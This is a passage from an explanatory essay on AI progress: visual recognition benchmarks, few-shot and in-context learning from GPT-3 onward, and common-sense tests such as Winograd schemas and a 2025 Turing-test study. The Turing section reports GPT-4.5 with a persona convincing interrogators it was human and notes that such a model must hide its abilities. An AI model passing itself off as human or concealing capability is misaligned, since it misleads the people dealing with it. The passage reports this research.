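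When people saw a rotated object for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell towards that of the networks, which suggests that recognising an object from an unusual angle takes extra mental steps. But one of the language models in the study, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 97.7%, so by 2024 at least one model had nearly closed the gap on this test. The GPT-4 and Claude models still did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

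Networks can also misclassify adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered in ways people cannot see. To make one, an attacker uses the same calculation as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes each pixel very slightly in the direction that increases the loss. In a 2014 demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in this way, and a network labelled it a gibbon. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the scores.

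### "Just pattern recognition"

People came to think less of pattern recognition as machines got better at it. Minsky and Simon had both treated it as a main part of intelligence. Today people often dismiss a system as "just pattern recognition", meaning it matches new inputs to regularities in its training data without understanding them.

Part of the change is that the term now covers an easier task. Bongard's solver has to find a new feature from twelve drawings, whereas an ImageNet network learns a fixed set of features from over a million labelled photographs. In 2015, networks could sort photographs about as accurately as a practised person, but no program had matched the average person on Bongard's problems. Critics could fairly say that the harder ability was still missing. Those who add the word "just" also assume that recognising patterns could never amount to understanding, and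 that claim needs a separate argument.

### Vision in the models of 2026

Most leading LLMs now accept images, which software converts into numerical codes that the model processes together with the words. They can therefore now attempt Bongard's problems. Langenfeld and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, solved 44 of the 99, slightly fewer than the average person. It solved 51 when it could also write short programs to check its proposed rules against the drawings. It failed a puzzle about a triangle on the concave side of an arc, although models do about as well as people on earlier puzzles about triangles and about concavity. ARC's grid puzzles, a more recent test, also require finding a rule from a few examples.

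Newer and much stronger models still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks such as following a rope through its crossings or counting the patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, and more reasoning barely helped. Coding agents that could write their own image-processing programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but often did not detect when those programs had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models do not reliably go back to the image to check a guess, whereas people do so when they move their eyes along the rope.

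The models in that study date from before the autumn of 2026, but a newer one has similar trouble with counting. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% right in at least one of three tries. It scored 83.4% at telling similar things apart but only 27.5% at counting. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures don't show how often it fails easy visual questions in general. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox applies here too, since a test built this way will always show machines failing at what people find easy.

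Models already score higher than people on some spatial judgements. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% on questions about relations such as which object is closer, while people scored 87.2%. On questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is only rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

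When the models fail, faulty logic is rarely the cause. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. Of these errors, 53% came from misperceiving something visible in the image, 41% from wrong inferences about what the image did not directly show, and 5% from abstract reasoning.

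## How did machines come to learn from a few examples?

The networks that matched a practised person on ImageNet had trained on about 1,200 labelled photographs per category. A child may need to see only a few hairbrushes or pineapples to learn what the word means, and by one estimate learns nine or ten new words a day until the end of high school. In the 2010s, a standard complaint about neural networks was that they needed far more examples than people do. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) called them "notoriously data hungry".

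One of their main examples was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A network called DQN had learned 49 Atari games and reached human level on 29 of them. On Frostbite, after 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached up to 96% of the professional's score, but one of them scored below 3.5% after two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and roughly equalled the professional within 20 minutes.

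A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people come to Frostbite with years of experience of other games and the world, while the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point. People learn quickly because they already know a great deal, so anyone who wants a machine to learn as quickly has to work out what that knowledge is.

### What Lake and colleagues thought was missing

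Some of the knowledge appears in infancy. By about two months, babies expect objects to go on existing, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. Lake and colleagues called this intuitive physics. With it, a new Frostbite player doesn't have to learn from the pixels that an ice floe is solid. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Someone who watches an expert steer away from the birds in the game can infer that birds are dangerous without dying first.

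The other ingredients concern learning itself. People build causal models of how the things they observe come about. A player who understands why the igloo grows can switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would need retraining. Compositionality means making new ideas out of familiar parts, as when someone sees an odd two-wheeled vehicle as wheels, a platform and handlebars. Learning to learn means using experience with earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. Lake and colleagues also wanted machines to combine slow planning with fast pattern recognition, because people act on their models within moments.

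They did not call these ingredients sufficient. They wrote that "we did not intend our list to be complete", and thought language would probably require something more. They were writing only about machines that learn and think as people do, and did not claim that every intelligent machine would need the ingredients. They took no position on whether engineers should build the ingredients in or let machines acquire them, but they doubted that ordinary training could produce them in a network of fixed design, however much data it had. They thought that idea deserved further exploration but were "not sure it is a realistic one".

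### Learning a character from one drawing

Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum had already built a program around compositionality, causality and learning to learn. They tested it on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the one-shot test, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else, all from one alphabet. In the 2015 results, people chose wrongly 4.5% of the time and the program 3.3%.

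The method, Bayesian program learning, represents each character as a short program for drawing it. The program joins small pen movements from a library into strokes and specifies how the strokes connect. Running it twice gives two slightly different drawings, as when a person writes the same letter twice. Given a new drawing, the system searches for programs that could plausibly have produced it, and uses them to judge whether another drawing shows the same character. One drawing can't show how much a character varies from writer to writer, so the system learns the usual amount of variation from other alphabets.

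About 150 characters from five alphabets were enough to train this program. With the same training, the best convolutional networks had a 23% error rate, according to Lake and colleagues, and with 30 alphabets they still made two to three times as many errors as people. But much of the program's success came from its designers building in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes. It could learn a new character from one example but could not have learned Frostbite, so one-shot learning in a single domain, like skill at chess, is not sufficient for general intelligence.

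Other researchers trained networks to learn quickly, an approach called meta-learning. The network trains on many small tasks, each with a few labelled examples of unfamiliar categories and a new item to classify. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new items, so the network gets better at using examples in general. The matching network, a design from 2016, compares a new image with each labelled example and gives the most similar examples the most influence on the answer. It did well at telling apart characters from different alphabets, though nobody had yet compared it with Bayesian program learning on characters from the same alphabet.

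### GPT-3

Predicting text can have a similar effect without anyone designing the small tasks. Many documents repeat a pattern, such as a list of words with their translations, and a model predicts such a document better if it works out the pattern. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) argued that pretraining is therefore a form of meta-learning. They used the term "in-context learning" for the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, and expected this ability to improve as models grew.

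To test this, the team at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. At the time, developers normally fine-tuned a language model for each task, training it further on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead kept GPT-3's weights fixed and put the task in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100.

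In one of their tests, the model had to restore words whose letters had moved round in a cycle. A short few-shot prompt for this might be:

```
lyinevitab = inevitably
etmark = market
engard =
```

GPT-3 handles this prompt like any other, by predicting the text that comes next. The first two lines make the most likely continuation of "engard =" an English word formed by moving the first two letters to the end, so a model that has picked up the pattern gives a high probability to "garden". Without those lines, almost anything could follow. The task is harder for the model than it looks, because it receives tokens rather than letters and has to work out how each token is spelled.

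The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on this test, which used 100 examples in the few-shot setting, and on four others.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Restoring cycled letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
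| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Examples helped for different reasons on different tasks. They could not teach GPT-3 the answers to trivia questions, which had to be in its weights already, and they raised its score by only 7 points. Its few-shot score was still higher than those of models fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory. On LAMBADA, the examples showed that the answer should be exactly one word. A single example lowered the score, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the format. The letter puzzles are the best evidence of learning, because GPT-3 could hardly solve them without examples and the puzzles are unlikely to have appeared in its training text.

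Brown and colleagues trained eight models on the same amount of text, and those with more weights generally benefited more from examples. The few-shot format lowered the smallest model's LAMBADA score by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones, while a model with 13 billion weights got only about half of the two-digit ones right. Memorization doesn't explain GPT-3's results, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions.

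GPT-3 had not mastered few-shot learning, however. Given 32 examples for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, it averaged 71.8, while the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. It did no better than chance on one of the tasks, which was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

### What people took GPT-3 to mean

GPT-3's designers had built in none of the ingredients that Lake and colleagues listed, but the model had acquired one of them, learning to learn, at least to some extent, by the method they had doubted. This did not show that it had acquired the others. Brown and colleagues noticed that it had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

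Some commentators immediately connected the result with AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the 2020 collection *Philosophers On GPT-3*, wrote that the model suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI. The writer Gwern Branwen thought it supported the *scaling hypothesis*, the view that intelligence comes from simple learning methods applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Because few-shot learning had appeared with scale, Branwen reasoned, other abilities might appear in the same way. On this view, few-shot learning is evidence that scale is sufficient for intelligence. Neither writer claimed that learning from a few examples by itself makes a machine general.

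Others thought this was exaggerated. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti tested GPT-3 on mathematics, semantics and ethics, and called any interpretation of it as the beginning of general AI "merely uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their paper, objected that the three tests had significant flaws. OpenAI's own chief executive also criticised the excitement, according to *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Brown and colleagues themselves expected scaling up pure text prediction to run into limits, so that developers would have to add something else, such as reinforcement learning or images.

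### How a model can learn without changing its weights

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or merely recognised tasks it had learned in pretraining. They suspected that this varied by task. A model can't learn French from ten sentence pairs, so examples of translation can only show it which of its skills to use. The letter puzzles looked more like new learning. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of what happens inside the model.

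All of them involve attention, which models like GPT-3 use to carry information from one token to another. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and gives each token a weight proportional to e^(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the lists. The head's output is the average of the values with these weights, so it copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the current token's query.

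**Induction heads** use attention to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a story mentions someone called Zorbla Finch, and "Zorbla" appears again later. A head in an early layer has already marked each token with the token before it, so "Finch" is marked as following "Zorbla". When the model reaches the second "Zorbla", a head in a later layer looks for a token marked this way, finds "Finch", and raises the probability that "Finch" comes next. The mechanism needs at least two attention operations in sequence, as Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*.

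Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that these heads form fairly suddenly early in training, and that models' ability to use their context improves sharply at the same time. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together. Copying also can't explain everything GPT-3 did. Given a prompt saying that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence containing "screeghed", a form that wasn't in the prompt.

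**Function vectors** are a more abstract mechanism. When a prompt pairs "apple" with "red" and "lime" with "green", certain heads produce a list of numbers that represents the task of naming a fruit's colour. If researchers extract this vector and add it to the model's internal state during a prompt with no examples, the model will often name the colour of the fruit it is given, which is good evidence that the vector controls the task. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors and found that few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the latter, especially in larger models. Many of these heads began as induction heads earlier in training. But most of this work uses simple tasks with one-word answers, and finding where a model represents a task doesn't explain how the model inferred it from the examples.

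**Implicit Bayesian inference** describes what the model computes, without specifying which parts compute it. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues argued that a model must infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the text, and that it does the same with a few-shot prompt. On this account, the model starts with a probability for each task it has learned, and each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit. Examples should therefore mainly help the model identify a task. Sewon Min and colleagues supported this in 2022 by showing that giving the examples random labels lowered accuracy only slightly.

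Jerry Wei and colleagues then reversed the labels consistently, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. Small models mostly kept giving the original labels, but large ones tended to give the reversed labels, so they must have been learning the labels from the prompt. A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that the large models recognised the task of using labels backwards. This makes the account hard to refute unless its defenders specify in advance which tasks a model can recognise.

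A model that has to infer its task from a prompt is limited by the information in that prompt. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, proved that some error is unavoidable when the possible tasks differ in more ways than the prompt can convey. In one of their examples, patients report pain on a ten-point scale, and no amount of training would let a model distinguish two patients who both report a 7 but need different treatment. A human doctor with only the same report would do no better, so the limit comes more from the prompt than from any weakness specific to machines.

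**Implicit gradient descent** is the idea that attention can imitate training. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to fit y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors sets w to η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂), where η is the step size. With η = 0.2, this gives w = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6. This prediction also equals η(y₁·x₁x + y₂·x₂x) = 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. That is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by the product of its x and the new x, which is what an attention head computes if it uses q·k directly as the weight. The head can therefore make the same prediction as a training step would, without changing any of the model's weights.

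Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers, the same type of network as GPT-3, can carry out several such steps in successive layers on problems of this kind. It is less clear whether models trained on ordinary text do this. Changing the order of the examples often changes a language model's answer, but it wouldn't change the result of a gradient step computed on all the examples at once.

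A more recent experiment suggests that recognising and learning can happen together. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned fruits to the points of a grid and gave models a list of the fruits passed on a random walk between neighbouring points. The models then had to say which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. The layout was new, so they could not have memorised it. The researchers could recover a map of neighbouring fruits from the models' internal states, but without solved examples the models made little use of it. Adding solved examples from other grids, with the fruits in different places, improved the accuracy of all nine models tested but did not make the map more accurate. Erasing the map hurt performance more with the solved examples than without them, which suggests that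 the examples had led the models to use a map they already had.

### What in-context learning leaves out

Whatever the mechanism, the model's weights stay the same. The model keeps what it learns from a prompt only as long as the prompt lasts, so a model that has just worked out the letter puzzle will need the examples again in a new conversation. For this reason, and because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, its few-shot learning was not continual learning.

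Pretraining also uses far more language than any child hears. Lee and colleagues generously estimate that a person encounters 1.4 billion tokens over ten years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, about 210 times as many, and Qwen2-0.5B, a small model from 2024, trained on 12 trillion, about 8,600 times as many. These ratios don't count what a child learns by seeing and touching, or whatever evolution has supplied. Still, the models' quick learning from prompts depends on very slow learning beforehand. This dependence counts heavily against them under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but hardly at all under the definitions based on work.

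Models have not always learned from examples in a prompt the way people do. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used the number game, in which a player sees one to four numbers that belong to an unstated concept and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 also belong. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of examples from an earlier study of people. When people saw a single number, such as 15, they thought nearby numbers and other multiples of 5 might also belong, while the model mostly accepted only the number it was given. With four examples, the model's answers were about as close to an ideal Bayesian learner's as people's answers were.

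The Bayesian learner gives each concept a prior probability and multiplies it by the likelihood of the examples, (1/s)^n, where s is how many numbers the concept contains and n is how many examples there are. For the examples 2 and 8, the even numbers get (1/50)² = 1/2,500 and the six powers of 2 from 2 to 64 get (1/6)² = 1/36. If the two concepts were equally probable beforehand, the powers of 2 are about 69 times more probable afterward. The learner then averages over all the concepts that fit the examples. A version that ignores the priors and picks the concept with the highest likelihood matched o1-mini best and people worst. This would explain the model's caution, since the concept with the highest likelihood for a single 15 is the one that contains only 15.

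GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four models are from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones. It also isn't exactly a failure, because a single number barely narrows down the concept. In the study, these models generalised from one example differently from people, and usually less far.

Developers are still improving in-context learning. Larger models adapt faster as they read, but they cost more to run. Lee and colleagues trained small models, with up to 1.2 billion weights, to pause at regular intervals and process the latest stretch of text again, a process they call sleep. The extra passes revise the keys and values the model has stored for that stretch but don't change its weights. On unfamiliar computer code, ordinary models had to read 2.1 times as much to predict as well as models that made one extra pass, and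 2.39 times as much to match models that made three. Training took roughly twice as much computing with one extra pass and four times as much with three. Nobody has yet shown that the gain carries over to the largest models, and Lee and colleagues note that a substantial gap in efficiency remains between models and people.

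## Do machines now understand language and have common sense?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine. The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample conversation, the machine declines to write a sonnet, then spends half a minute adding 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, but a person might easily make the same mistake.

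Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Later organisers treated this forecast as a pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges that it was human, and the organisers announced that it had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge.

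McCarthy wanted machines to draw the obvious conclusions that people draw all day. His *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as logical formulas and reason from them. By his definition, a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it knows and what someone tells it. In his example, the program knows that a man is at his desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. It also knows that he can walk anywhere at home and drive anywhere in the county. It should conclude that to get to the airport, he needs to walk to the car and then drive.

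The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that this conclusion did not follow, since the man could call a taxi or cancel the flight. The car might also have a flat tyre, and nobody could list every such exception. People assume that things are normal until something suggests otherwise. McCarthy and others later developed logics that allowed a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information contradicted it, but a program would still need an enormous number of everyday facts.

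In 1984 Doug Lenat set out to write down common-sense facts. His Cyc project employed people to enter them in a logical language, including facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things once they die. Cyc kept facts that hold only in some settings in separate contexts, so it could record both that vampires don't exist and that Dracula is a vampire. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would need at least 250,000 rules. He hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

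According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc took forty years, about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, and accumulated some 30 million assertions. It found some commercial uses but never became able to educate itself, and Liu found no evidence that it had general intelligence. A much-repeated anecdote illustrates one difficulty. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, so when it processed a story about a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor, it asked whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

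Cyc grew far beyond Lenat's early estimate, even allowing that many of its 30 million assertions were simple facts rather than rules. A defender of Lenat's approach can always reply that it never had enough common sense for other abilities to follow.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque wanted a test that would be harder to game than Turing's and easier to score. In the best-known example from his 2011 paper, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the test-taker must say what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Readers get this right without noticing they had to work anything out, apparently because they know how containers work. Levesque named the test after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar pair of sentences about a city council and some demonstrators.

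Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, set out the conditions that each pair had to meet:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. The pronoun naturally refers to a different noun phrase in each.
4. The meanings of single words don't give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, because pills can't be pregnant.
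5. Word frequencies don't give it away either. A sentence about whether a racecar or a school bus was going "so fast" fails, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily.

The pairing is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. If the examiner picks one of the two at random, this program, like any other that ignores the changed word, will average 50%, whereas people score about 95%.

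Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern developed the challenge. They believed that a system with the knowledge to solve these problems would also know much more and have some way of acquiring further knowledge. Good pairs were hard to write. Davis could produce about three an hour, and the standard public collection contains only 285 sentences.

Several researchers warned the creators of the Winograd Schema Challenge early on. Hofstadter, who had long since given up his guess about chess, emailed Davis in February 2011 to predict that people would find brute-force techniques for the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was only one type of example among thousands. Craig Boutillier asked the creators whether success on the challenge alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy thought a smart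 graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.

The warnings seemed premature at first. In the only contest, held in 2016, six programs answered 60 unpaired pronoun questions in a qualifying round, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others relied on knowledge that their designers had entered to suit the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and his colleagues used a pretrained language model to reach 72.5% on 273 of the original sentences. Another group reached 90.1% that November.

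### How a model can choose the right noun

A language model can answer these questions by comparing probabilities. The tester replaces "it" with each candidate in turn, then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the words that follow. If the model gives "is too large" a probability of 2% after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy", and 0.5% after the same words ending in "the suitcase" instead, its answer is the trophy. A model that represented the sizes of things would get these probabilities right, but so might a model that relied on something much simpler.

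Some of the sentences broke the fifth condition. A 2018 study found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273. In one sentence, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one nearby, and will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. When Kocijan and his co-authors searched Google, it reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". A model can learn this pattern without inferring where Joe lives.

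The answers were also available on the web. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) found 58.2% of the Winograd sentences in one large collection of training text and about 30% in another. The systems that scored about 90% had also trained on thousands of similar pronoun questions, so they could learn patterns specific to that kind of question.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the scoring was too lenient as well. One remedy is to give credit only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right. A model that ignores the changed word then scores 0% instead of 50%, and random guessing scores 25%. A model that gets 90% of single sentences right will get both sentences right in 80% to 90% of pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pair. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for lenient scoring, flawed sentences and leaked knowledge together, the models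 they tested scored significantly lower.

Rewording can also lower scores. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased questions from WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 Winograd-style problems, so that the missing word came last. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 78% to 70%, and the largest OPT model's from 69% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Memorisation had little effect on the WinoGrande scores. With the missing word at the end, however, the researchers measured the probability of the candidate answer itself rather than of the words after it, and this change may account for some of the drop. All of the models were also old by 2025.

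Davis and Morgenstern helped write the 2022 paper, which concluded that solving the challenge is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". They had assumed that a machine would need common sense because people seem to use it. They also acknowledged that even a flawless version would have covered too little, since, for example, only one of the pairs concerned what one person knows about another's beliefs.

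Hofstadter was right about the conclusion but only partly right about the method, because he expected clever engineers to build tricks for this one narrow problem. Training on pronoun questions helped the 2019 systems, but GPT-3 got 88.3% of the 273 sentences right without such training, although some of the sentences were in its training text. Models met the challenge through general text prediction, which also let them translate and answer trivia questions.

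### Turing's game in 2025

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a close version of Turing's imitation game. The 284 participants were undergraduates and people paid to take part online. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A machine that imitated a person perfectly would be chosen half the time.

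GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 were each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The longer one also gave it a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 38% |
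| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% |

The controls were GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns what someone types back into a question. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Guessing or inattention can't explain that result, because interrogators identified ELIZA correctly 77% of the time.

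The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without adding to its knowledge or its ability to reason. It mainly changed the model's style, and many interrogators judged by style because they spent their few minutes on small talk. ELIZA came within seven percentage points of the 30% threshold that organisers had taken from Turing's forecast, so that threshold was a weak test. Jones and Bergen's contest was much more demanding, because the machine had to compete directly with a real person. Its result is strong evidence that a 2025 model could pass for human in a short chat with an ordinary stranger, but weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the contest included no long games or expert interrogators.

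The game also penalises a machine for being too capable. An interrogator would soon identify a model that could prove a hard theorem in seconds, so the model has to hide what it can do, as Turing's imaginary machine did by pausing before it answered an addition problem. A model could therefore fail simply because it didn't hide its abilities well.

### The broad language tests

Researchers had meanwhile been combining language tasks into larger tests, and models soon caught up with people on those too. GLUE, a set of nine tasks, appeared in 2018, and a model passed its estimated human score of 87.1 in mid-2019. Its designers replaced it that year with SuperGLUE, which had tasks that were still hard for models. A Microsoft system narrowly beat SuperGLUE's human score of 89.8 at the start of 2021.

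Both tests contained Winograd sentences. GLUE turned them into questions about whether one statement follows from another, such as "The demonstrators feared violence" from Winograd's sentence about the council. Early systems did no better on these than a program that always gave the most common answer. Kocijan and colleagues found that a model did much better when they turned the examples back into pronoun questions. A low score can therefore result from an awkward question format as well as from a missing ability.

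MMLU, introduced in 2020, tested knowledge more than language, with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-3 got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and GPT-4 got 86.4% in 2023. Later models passed 90%, slightly above the test designers' estimate of 89.8% for experts. A re-examination of the questions suggested that about 6% contain errors, which leaves little room for meaningful improvement. Texas A&M University (2026) says MMLU is no longer challenging enough to test advanced systems meaningfully.

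### Is it understanding?

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that high test scores could not show understanding in a system trained only on text. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to achieve and usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression therefore means recovering that intent. For example, someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed. Training text includes the sentence but not the wish or the cold room, so they concluded that a model can't learn from text alone how such sentences relate to what speakers intend by them.

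Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts it and replies in one person's place. This works for small talk, because the octopus has seen plenty of it. Then the person on the other island reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what would help.

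Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on a vast amount of Java code, with no comments and no record of what any program does when it runs. Such a model might learn to write code that looks right, but they argued that it would be unfair to ask it to carry out a program, because nothing in its training connects the code to its effects.

William Merrill and colleagues replied in 2021 that form can carry some evidence about meaning. Programmers write assertions, lines stating that two expressions must be equal at some point in a program, much as people mostly write sentences they believe. Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner who can consult enough assertions could work out which expressions are equivalent, as long as each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If values depend on context, as they do with variables, the problem can become impossible for any algorithm.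 The proof therefore does not guarantee that text reveals all relations of meaning in an ordinary language, where context matters constantly.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill disputed the definition itself in 2022, arguing that much of a word's meaning comes from how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than from what the word refers to. People understand "unicorn" without having seen one, and they know much about distant countries and historical events only through words. On this view, a model that has learned how concepts relate to each other has learned much of their meaning, even though it has never seen or touched anything.

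Experimental evidence also suggests that learning to predict symbols can produce a representation of what those symbols describe. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the discs from the model's internal state, and when they edited this state to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, whereas a conversation on a desert island doesn't determine how a bear behaves. Even so, the experiment rules out the idea that text predictors can only store which symbols follow which.

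The octopus argument has held up poorly as a prediction of practical failures. Bender and Koller included an appendix in which GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, produced nonsense when asked for help with the bear. Gwern Branwen tried the same problem on GPT-3 soon afterwards and got sensible replies. GPT-3 was not in the octopus's position, since it had read far more than two islanders' messages, including descriptions of bears and advice about them. But defending the argument this way means conceding that enough text can make up for never having seen a bear, at least when the task is to give advice.

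Bender and Koller's conceptual argument is more durable, but it applies to fewer and fewer systems. They allowed that a model might learn meaning if its training connected language to something else. Many of today's models learn from images as well as text, and from the results of running the code they write. For these models, people disagree about whether such connections are rich enough to give them meaning.

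Leading models now understand language to a high degree, though not perfectly, if understanding means working out what someone wants from ordinary language and responding appropriately on almost any subject. A language test can't show whether they understand in a sense that requires having experiences or intentions of their own. Turing devised the imitation game partly to avoid that question.

### Does a common-sense score predict anything else?

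After models beat the Winograd challenge, Kocijan and colleagues doubted that any collection of short questions of one kind could adequately test common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) examined part of this problem by checking whether models that score well on common-sense tests also do well on other tasks that seem to require common sense. They gave four well-known tests, including WinoGrande, to 23 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The models then attempted eight other tasks, such as inferring what a character with a false belief will think, recognising sarcasm, and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

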